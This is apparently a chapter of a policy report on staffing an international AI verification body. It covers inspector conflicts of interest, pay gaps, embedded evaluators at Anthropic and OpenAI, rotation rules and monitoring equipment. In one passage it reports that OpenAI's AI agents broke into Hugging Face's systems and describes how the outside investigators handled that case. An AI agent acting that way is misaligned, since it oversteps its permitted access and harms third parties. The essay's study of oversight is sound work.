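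The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation replaced the US AI Safety Institute in 2025. Like its predecessor, it is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, in the Commerce Department. American federal agencies normally hire only US citizens. Federal law also makes it a crime, with some exemptions, for employees to work on a matter that affects their own financial interests. An employee with a large holding in an AI company must therefore usually sell it or stay out of that company's tests.

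The EU AI Office is part of the European Commission, which normally requires its staff to be EU citizens. In 2024 the Office recruited technology specialists as contract agents, who are temporary Commission employees. National officials can also join the Commission on secondment.

These bodies cooperate through a network that governments launched in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It was designed as a forum, and the member institutes' own staff carry out its joint tests, so it could not supply a verification body with sworn inspectors.

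National AI institutes also depend on the companies they test. FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute* describes the 2024 agreements under which the two companies gave the American institute access to major new models before and after release. The agreements were voluntary, so an institute that embarrassed a company might have found the next one harder to negotiate.

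### Former employers, shares and future jobs

Nuclear inspectors may feel loyal to a government, but few own part of an enrichment plant. AI companies commonly pay senior engineers partly in shares, which they may keep after they leave. If an inspector holds $1 million of shares in a former employer, and a finding that delays its next model would lower the share price by 5 per cent, reporting that finding honestly would cost the inspector $50,000. The same shares would also give the inspector a reason to be harsh with a rival company.

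A verification body could require inspectors to sell their shares in AI companies. Shares in a listed company are easy to sell, but employees of a private company can often sell only when the company arranges it. Until inspectors have sold their shares, the body would have to keep them away from the files of that company and its competitors.

The pay gap makes future jobs harder to deal with. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of IAEA and OPCW inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, and that of senior engineers on the most advanced AI at $500,000 to $3 million, but cite no source for either range. UN pay scales roughly support the figures for inspectors. An IAEA inspector at the P-3 grade starts on a tax-free base salary of a little over $60,000, and a cost-of-living allowance for Vienna adds very roughly half as much again. The range for engineers probably includes shares, and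 there is no official scale to check it against.

The table adds two British public-sector jobs, with dollar figures at about $1.33 to the pound.

| Job | Annual pay |
|---|---|
| IAEA or OPCW inspector, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues | $80,000–130,000 |
| Post at the Alan Turing Institute, open only to people eligible for Developed Vetting (2026) | £45,505–51,465 (about $61,000–68,000) |
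| Research scientist at AISI (2026) | £85,000–135,000 (about $113,000–180,000) |
| Senior engineer on the most advanced AI, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues | $500,000–3 million |

The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, offered its post for two years. AISI pays much more because it adds a "technical talent allowance" to civil service salaries. In 2024 the allowance made up about half of total pay. Even so, AISI's best-paid research scientists earn little more than a third of the lowest figure for senior engineers.

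The prospect of a company salary can influence an inspector even if she has no offer. Suppose she earns $130,000 a year and could later earn $500,000 at one of the companies she inspects. Over five years, the company job would pay her an extra $1.85 million. If a severe report lowers her chance of getting that job by ten percentage points, reporting honestly costs her an expected $185,000, more than a year's pay. If the body has a 20 per cent chance of catching her when she slants the report, and dismissal would cost her the last two years of her contract, or $260,000, the expected penalty for slanting it is only $52,000.

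These figures are invented and leave out conscience and the damage to her reputation. Companies may also value a reputation for rigour. But an inspector who has angered one government can look for work in other countries, while only a few companies pay AI specialists this well.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic and OpenAI have begun to admit outside evaluators. On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company, and Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Both companies then signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement among AI companies to work with an outside auditor or evaluator.

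Anthropic already had close business ties to the owner of its first embedded evaluator. On 18 September it named Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, to the role. Anthropic will pay for the work directly, according to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, although it thinks the money should eventually come from governments or a pooled fund. Nine months earlier, Anthropic (2025) had announced a partnership in which about 30,000 Accenture employees would be trained to use its Claude models and a dedicated Accenture group would help persuade businesses to adopt them.

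On the day of the Faculty announcement, more than 100 AI researchers published a letter on evaluator independence. They wanted evaluators to have no other significant commercial business with the leading AI companies and to accept no payment that depended on their findings. Accenture appears to fail the first condition. With about 799,000 employees and $70 billion in annual revenue, it could survive without Anthropic's business, but the managers who run the partnership have a reason to keep Anthropic happy.

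Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a Californian non-profit, has fewer financial ties. It funds its work at Anthropic itself and accepts no money from AI companies or their executives. Critics, including the former White House adviser David Sacks, still question its independence because of its links to Anthropic's investors and staff. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started work with access similar to an employee's. It also said that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate.

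On 16 November, OpenAI named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. All four employ the people they send to work with OpenAI for a limited time. The table compares three of the arrangements.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team and time | Six people, on Anthropic's premises and equipment | Six people for four months | A team for six weeks from early December |
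| Access | Almost everything except user data, legal matters and details of model design | Selected models, training data and monitoring systems | A handful of models, selected tests and safety documents |
| Contact with employees | Staff may share anything outside the excluded categories | Staff whom OpenAI has approved; Apollo must involve OpenAI before a substantive talk with others | Researchers whom OpenAI has approved |
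| Limits on publication | Anthropic may require redactions in categories agreed in advance | OpenAI may ask for redactions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI may ask for redactions; no results on models it has not released |

The details of METR's access come from TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic apre Claude a METR* and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

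OpenAI's terms fall short of Altman's promise. Transluce wrote in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access was not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for this work exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

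OpenAI must also approve each member of Transluce's team, and can screen them for security risks and conflicts of interest. This resembles designation, but a state that keeps refusing OPCW inspectors has to answer to the other members on the Executive Council. Transluce can take a dispute to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Its better remedy is its right to publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce takes no payment for the pilot, though OpenAI provides the computing power, equipment and workspace.

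Unlike the other assessors, Goodfire will study the inside of OpenAI's models during training and help to fix faults. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the main audience for Goodfire's work is OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will also publish findings. Because it will help to repair the models, it may later have to judge its own repairs.

The companies also worry about evaluators' loyalties. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that they feared evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals. One proposal was to bar anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods among its protocols. These rules protect the company's secrets and could make it harder for an evaluator to favour one company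 over another. But METR, which works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, would need separate teams under the proposed bar, which would be expensive for a small organisation in a field with few experts.

### What dependence on access can do

Evaluators who accept no money from a company still need its permission to enter. In August 2026 METR and Redwood Research reported on an incident in which OpenAI's AI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Their three investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits, and received a more complete set of records only on the last. They changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. According to Reuters, they stood by their findings and said that OpenAI's redactions had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They also admitted that fear of discouraging companies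 from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted and edited the report.

That admission is unusually good evidence because it counts against the people who made it. OpenAI did not have to threaten them. An IAEA inspector has less reason to worry about being invited back, since the safeguards agreement obliges the state to admit the Agency, although states sometimes refuse, as Iran has.

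The investigators also had too much material to read, and gave much of the analysis to AI agents. They warned that these agents had much worse judgement than human researchers, according to *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) in Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI. Inspectors who rely on such tools would often have to get them from a company they inspect or one of its competitors. A verification body would therefore need to check both its staff and its software for bias.

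Employees who talk to evaluators also take risks. Under terms quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to OpenAI's staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said publicly that they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI disputed this. Both men had worked for outside evaluators in 2025, Balesni at Apollo Research and Korbak at the UK AI Security Institute. In a field this small, an inspector will often question former colleagues, some of whom may later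 be able to hire him.

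## Staffing designs for an AI verification body

Proposals for verifying an AI agreement devote much more space to chips than to inspectors. The most detailed draft treaty assigns much of the inspecting to American and Chinese officials. Other proposals do not specify whether inspectors would work for governments or for an international body.

### What the proposals say about staff

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty to stop anyone building AI far more capable than humans. All four authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which considers such AI a threat to human survival. The treaty would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ calculations and require approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Sixteen Nvidia H100 chips would reach the lower limit in about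 a week.

The United States and China would at first be the only members of the treaty's Executive Council, which would act by consensus. The Council would appoint the head of a technical body for a four-year term, renewable once, and could recall them. Neither government could remove the head alone, but either could block a second term. The article on the Council does not specify grounds for recall, so the head would lack the security that the ILO's tribunal thought essential in Bustani's case.

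Many of the inspectors would be national officials. A training run above the lower limit would need written approval from inspectors "representing the U.S. and the PRC", and either side could refuse. The two governments would also interview researchers and place auditors inside high-risk organisations. This arrangement is close to mutual inspection and suits two rivals that trust only their own people. It would suit a company in a third country much less, because officials from either of two competing states could stop its work, perhaps for commercial reasons.

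*Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, takes no position on whether an international institution is desirable. They would have human inspectors check a data centre's hardware at the start, recheck parts of it after repairs or a challenge, and make random visits. They think a reasonable number of people could do this, and that someone walking through a data centre would learn few secrets.

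Harack and colleagues worry more about "assessors", who would examine code, data or models, because nobody can wipe a person's memory. One control they suggest is to ban former assessors from working for any state or major AI company for some years. In an extreme case, assessors might live and work in a sealed facility for years, which Harack and colleagues consider unworkable in most situations. Even the employment ban would exclude seconded officials, because they have to return to working for a government.

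Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose a new organisation modelled on the OPCW. It would mainly monitor electricity use, chip exports and cloud computing, and send inspectors when something looked wrong. They regard the OPCW's seven-year service limit as a warning, but leave staffing to later work. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) refer to "national or international inspectors" without choosing between them, and also leave institutional design to future research.

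In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) reviews 24 of the IAEA's tools without arguing for or against a similar agency for AI. Two practices she describes matter for staffing. Each analyst covers a portfolio of countries, and the Agency compares a state's reports with what inspectors collect and with outside information, including what other states volunteer.

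Two newer proposals are less detailed and, as reported, describe what a body would do rather than who would work for it. In September 2026, the Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, called for an international institution that could set standards and help with verification. Støre compared it to the IAEA, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). In October, about 400 scientists called for a body to oversee containment standards and keep a register of serious incidents, according to Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026).

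### Three ways to fill 140 posts

An AI verification body with 140 inspectors, analysts and specialists could employ all of them as sworn staff, or it could rely on teams that national AI institutes lend for two years at a time. A mixed body could have a sworn core of 100 people, who alone decide and report, and 40 seconded specialists in limited roles. Secondees would then make up 29 per cent of the staff, just under the one-third share at which Hammarskjöld expected serious strain.

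None of these bodies could keep people at every large data centre. Keeping one inspector on site day and night takes about five employees, because a week has 168 hours and staff need leave. The 38 site inspectors in the table below could cover seven sites this way, so the body would have to rely mostly on visits and cameras.

The table divides the posts in the mixed body. The numbers are illustrative, and the restrictions on secondees resemble those on the IAEA's type A experts.

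| Post | Number | Could a government lend the person? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managers and team leaders | 18 | No | They decide where to inspect and sign the findings |
| Analysts responsible for countries and companies | 24 | No | They draft findings and see the evidence from every source |
| Site inspectors, who also install cameras and seals | 38 | No | Someone who installs equipment can hide a recorder in it |
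| Assessors of models, code and training data | 12 | No | They see what a rival company or state would most like to copy |
| Intelligence office | 4 | No | A lent official could tell a government what others had reported |
| Security and access records | 4 | No | They investigate leaks, including leaks to governments |
| Designers of tests for dangerous abilities | 16 | Yes | National institutes have the expertise, and others can review a test before anyone uses it |
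| Developers of monitoring equipment | 14 | Yes | They can work on prototypes, away from inspected sites |
| Trainers and technical advisers | 10 | Yes | They can teach and answer questions without seeing the evidence |

Test designers are the riskiest of the seconded specialists. A designer who knows his own country's models could write a test that they would pass, so a specialist from another country should review his work. The body should also keep some tests secret from him until it has used them.

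### Four cases that separate the designs

Suppose inspectors at an American data centre cannot account for 3.6 million chip-hours, and the company blames crashes. If national institutes supply all the teams, an American team has a reason to accept that explanation, and the United States will dismiss a Chinese team's doubts as political. The body would need a third-country team experienced enough to judge the records. If all the inspectors were sworn international staff, an American inspector could sign an adverse finding without fear of recall, though she might still hope to work for her government later.

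A sworn core would keep seconded Americans off the case from the start. If one of them were the only person who understood the company's system for restarting failed runs, analysts could send him written questions without showing him the evidence. He might mislead them, but his answers would be on record for someone else to check.

The mixed design still needs strict limits on what secondees can see. If 2 per cent of secondees would secretly pass information home, a body with 140 secondees would have a 94 per cent chance of employing at least one who would do so, and a body with 40 would have a 55 per cent chance. If only three secondees worked on a particular test, the chance that at least one of them would leak information about it would be about 6 per cent.

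The choice of staff matters more when they have access to a company's model weights. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model. A government might want a rival's weights for its own military or companies. The United States would be very unlikely to give a team from a Chinese institute access to an American company's weights, and China would probably refuse an American team. Each might admit a team from an ally, but the other would have little reason to believe that team if it reported no violations.

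Harack and colleagues suggest testing models in a neutral data centre that both sides have checked and jointly control. Each side could review the test software, and a human assessor inside would send out only a yes or no on whether the model complied. This protects the company, but other states cannot check the assessor's reasoning, so they have to trust the assessor even more. Having two sworn assessors answer separately could reduce this problem. The seconded specialists could design the tests beforehand without entering the data centre.

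The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted would instead entitle the technical body to copies of a model, both during training and once finished. The body's staff could examine them at greater length, but a single disloyal employee could do far more damage.

If an American intelligence agency wanted to report a hidden cluster of chips in China, it could brief the Americans on a team of seconded officials without leaving any record. China would call the inspection an American operation, even if the tip were true. A body with only sworn international staff could follow UNMOVIC's example and receive such tips through one small office that gives no intelligence in return. But the agency might send that office only a summary, because nobody there would hold an American security clearance.

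In a mixed body, a cleared American secondee who read the original intelligence behind a US tip and vouched for it would add little, because he depends on the government that supplied the tip. Someone from another country with access to the original would be more persuasive, though an ally might share the US agency's mistakes. The office would do better to look for support in the body's own records, such as records of chips that left a factory but never reached a declared data centre. Requiring such support before every inspection would protect China from invented tips but delay some inspections of real violations.

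The designs differ least in how they handle an evaluator who wants to return to an AI developer. With lent teams, how soon he could move would depend on the rules of the institute that employs him, which could differ by country. An all-sworn body or a sworn core could set one rule for everyone who handles company secrets. It could also require staff to report any job talks, and then take them off that company's files at once. But sworn staff would be as tempted to leave as lent staff, because AI developers pay so much more.

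A waiting period only partly removes this temptation. Over five years, the inspector in the earlier pay example could expect to lose $185,000 by reporting honestly, but only $52,000 by slanting her report. If she had to wait two years before joining the company, she could collect its higher salary for only three of the five years, and honesty would cost her $111,000. She would still lose less by slanting her report.

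If a second evaluator repeated the tests and raised the chance of catching her from 20 to 50 per cent, the expected penalty would be $130,000, which exceeds $111,000 but not $185,000. With these invented figures, the body needs both the waiting period and the repeated tests.

### Limits, rotation and later jobs

No published proposal sets values for these rules in an AI body. The values in the next table are original suggestions, based on the arithmetic above and the experience of the IAEA and the OPCW. They apply to the mixed body. The 24 analysts and 12 assessors are the 36 people who handle company secrets, and the costs assume that everyone serves a full term.

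| Rule | Suggested value | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Service limit for sworn staff | A trial year, then a single nine-year contract | 10 recruits a year for 100 posts, against 14 with a seven-year limit |
| Length of a loan | Three years, without renewal | 13 recruits a year for 40 posts, against 20 with two-year loans |
| Rotation | Three years on one company's file, then six months away from company secrets | About 5 of the 36 away from company files at any time |
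| Cooling-off for recruits from companies | Sell all AI shares first; two years off the former employer's file | About 7 of the 36 barred from one company's file if all came from companies |
| Cooling-off for recruits from governments | Two years off the home country's file; the whole loan for secondees | All 40 secondees and up to 20 sworn staff barred from one country's file |
| Cooling-off before joining a company | Two years after last handling its file: one on other work in the body, one on paid leave | About 4 of the 36 on other work, plus 4 salaries for people on leave |
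| Cooling-off after returning to a government | Two years without working on any country or company whose secrets the official saw | No extra posts, but institutes may lend fewer people |

The long contract is meant to make sworn staff less dependent on their next employer and on anyone who could block a renewal. Managers could remove a poor recruit during the trial year, but after that they would need to prove misconduct or seriously poor work.

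Secondments should be shorter because knowledge of AI goes out of date quickly. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that AI capabilities change on cycles of 6 to 24 months, so a specialist's knowledge could be up to six cycles old by the end of a three-year secondment. Sworn staff would face this problem for longer, so the body would have to give them time for training and have new secondees teach them what had changed. A ban on renewing secondments would also prevent an official's government from using renewal to reward or punish them halfway through their service.

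The six-month gap between an evaluator's company files addresses companies' fear that evaluators will carry secrets to rivals. Evaluators could spend the gap counting chips or training recruits. The body could assign two analysts to each country file and move only one at a time, so that someone always remembered the earlier inspections.

Harack and colleagues propose a similar way to make waiting periods cheaper. Assessors would see the most sensitive material early in their service and do less sensitive work afterwards, so part of the restriction would pass while they were still doing useful work. Under the suggested rule, one year of the two-year restriction would pass this way. Someone who resigned suddenly would have to spend both years outside the body, which would need to pay for at least the first.

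The waiting period after service would probably deter the most candidates. If it put off a quarter of suitable people, the body would have to find about 13 otherwise willing candidates for every 10 it hired. Early departures could increase the need for recruits even more. If sworn staff stayed four years on average, the core would need 25 recruits a year instead of 10, whatever the service limit.

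### Would sworn staff be too slow and too badly paid?

A new body would need months to advertise posts, check applicants and train them, while a national institute could send a team within weeks. UNSCOM's quick start in Iraq shows this advantage. That speed is a reason to borrow staff at the beginning, but not to let them sign findings or to keep them in the same posts ten years later.

Pay is a harder problem, but fixing it would cost little by the standards of the AI industry. Raising the pay of the 36 people who handle company secrets from $130,000 to $300,000 would cost about $6.1 million a year. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100 chips at around $500,000 in 2025, so each year of the raise would cost about as much as 200 chips.

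Higher pay would also make it easier for the inspector in the earlier example to be honest. With a salary of $300,000, she would gain $200,000 a year by moving to a $500,000 job at the company. A ten-point drop in her chance of getting that job would cost her an expected $100,000 over five years. Dismissal would cost her two years' pay, or $600,000, so a 20 per cent chance of being caught would give an expected penalty of $120,000. That would make honesty the better choice even without a waiting period, but it would not be enough for an inspector who could earn $3 million at a company.

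Governments may object to paying some international staff more than twice as much as others. An AI body could pay specialists a technical allowance, as the UK AI Security Institute does, and publish the amounts, so that no government could secretly top up its own nationals' pay.

If an agreement stopped the most advanced AI development, companies would need fewer people to train large models. Scher and colleagues point to the International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994 to keep former Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful work. A verification body could likewise hire engineers whose projects the agreement had ended, but some of them might hope for the agreement to collapse so they could return to better-paid work.

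### Would the United States and China admit them?

The two governments whose participation matters most also have the most to hide. Each will want to know who enters its data centres and may refuse anyone it has not investigated. States can already object to named inspectors during designation, but if each government also insisted on running its own security checks, it could demand personal information and use the results to pressure staff.

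Refusals could quickly reduce the number of staff available for inspections. Suppose 56 of the body's 140 staff are American, 14 are Chinese and 70 come from other countries. If the United States refuses Chinese staff, China refuses Americans, and nobody inspects their own country, only the 70 from other countries can work in either the United States or China. Recruiting the best-qualified applicants without regard to nationality could therefore leave the body short of people for its most important inspections. It would need to train more specialists from third countries, even if American applicants initially had more experience.

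The treaty could also fix a weakness in the IAEA and OPCW rules, which protect the number of inspectors more than their skills. It could require each state to keep at least six of the twelve assessors on its accepted list, not counting its own nationals, and set similar minimums for chip and data-centre specialists. A state that fell below a minimum would have a month to accept replacements before the body reported it to the other members.

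The United States and China could still send observers to each other's sites to watch the measurements, keep copies of agreed data and attach objections. The sworn staff would reach their own conclusion. Argentina and Brazil already use their own inspectors through ABACC, while the IAEA reaches separate conclusions. If the United States and China insisted on approving every inspector and every finding, the treaty would be a bilateral arrangement with an international secretariat. They might accept that, but other countries would have little reason to trust it.

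### Can machines replace trust in inspectors?

Good monitoring equipment would limit how much confidential information staff could learn and how much they could distort findings. Software that both sides had examined could test a model without showing anyone its weights, and sealed sensors could record a data centre's activity all year. A body that used these tools would depend less on the honesty of any one inspector.

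When Scher and Thiergart reviewed this equipment in November 2024, they found that the vast majority of the approaches they examined still needed years of research, and that physical inspections could often replace them. An agreement signed before the equipment was ready would therefore depend more on people.

Staff would still have important decisions to make even with mature equipment. Suppose a network monitors 1,000 data centres and wrongly raises an alarm at 1 per cent of them each month. Analysts would have to distinguish any real alarm from ten false ones a month, and a disloyal analyst could dismiss a real one as false.

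Andersson Sundén and colleagues would limit that power by having anomalies trigger inspections automatically. In this example, the rule would produce 120 unnecessary inspections a year, or about 13 for each of nine four-person teams, which might be manageable. If the false-alarm rate rose to 5 per cent, each team would have 67 a year. Someone would then have to make the system less sensitive, and that person could choose a setting that missed a favoured country's violations.

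The staff who install the equipment also need to be trustworthy. The unconfirmed report of hidden antennas in UNSCOM's cameras shows why states would worry about technicians seconded by a country with a major intelligence service. Inspectors from different countries could check each installation, but the inspected state would still have to believe that they were not working together.

### Starting with lent staff

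A new body could open with 20 sworn staff and 80 seconded officials. If it added 20 sworn staff and cut ten seconded officials each year, it would have 60 of each after two years and reach the mixed design of 100 sworn and 40 seconded after four. The first 20 sworn staff should include the head, the team leaders, the intelligence office and the people who sign findings, even if seconded officials do most of the technical work.

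During the first two years, seconded officials would have to inspect sites and examine company records, which the final design forbids them to do. The body could keep them off files involving their own countries and avoid the most sensitive material until it had enough sworn assessors. It would find fewer violations in that period than a fully staffed body would, and it should say so in its reports.

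The change to UN contracts after UNSCOM shows why seconded officials need to overlap with the sworn staff who replace them. By the time UNMOVIC had a staffing plan, about two thirds of the old professional staff had left. In a gradual conversion, each departing official could work beside a sworn successor for several months. The body should also vary the length of its first contracts between six and ten years, so that many of the founding staff don't reach the service limit at the same time.

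Some lent officials would want to stay. The founding treaty should let them resign from their governments and compete for sworn posts without those governments' consent. Otherwise a government could try to keep its hold over them, as the Soviet Union did in Yakimetz's case. Institutes that fear losing their best people might refuse to lend them, so the treaty could require a former secondee to wait six months before taking a sworn post, which would give the institute time to find a replacement.

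The treaty should set the end date for temporary loans of staff. The OPCW began rehiring inspectors as an exceptional and interim measure and was still renewing that measure ten years later. Governments used to paying for lent staff would have similar reasons to keep the arrangement, because it would save them money and place their officials where they could learn a great deal. If each temporary post expired unless two-thirds of the members voted to extend it, those governments would have to persuade other members to keep it.
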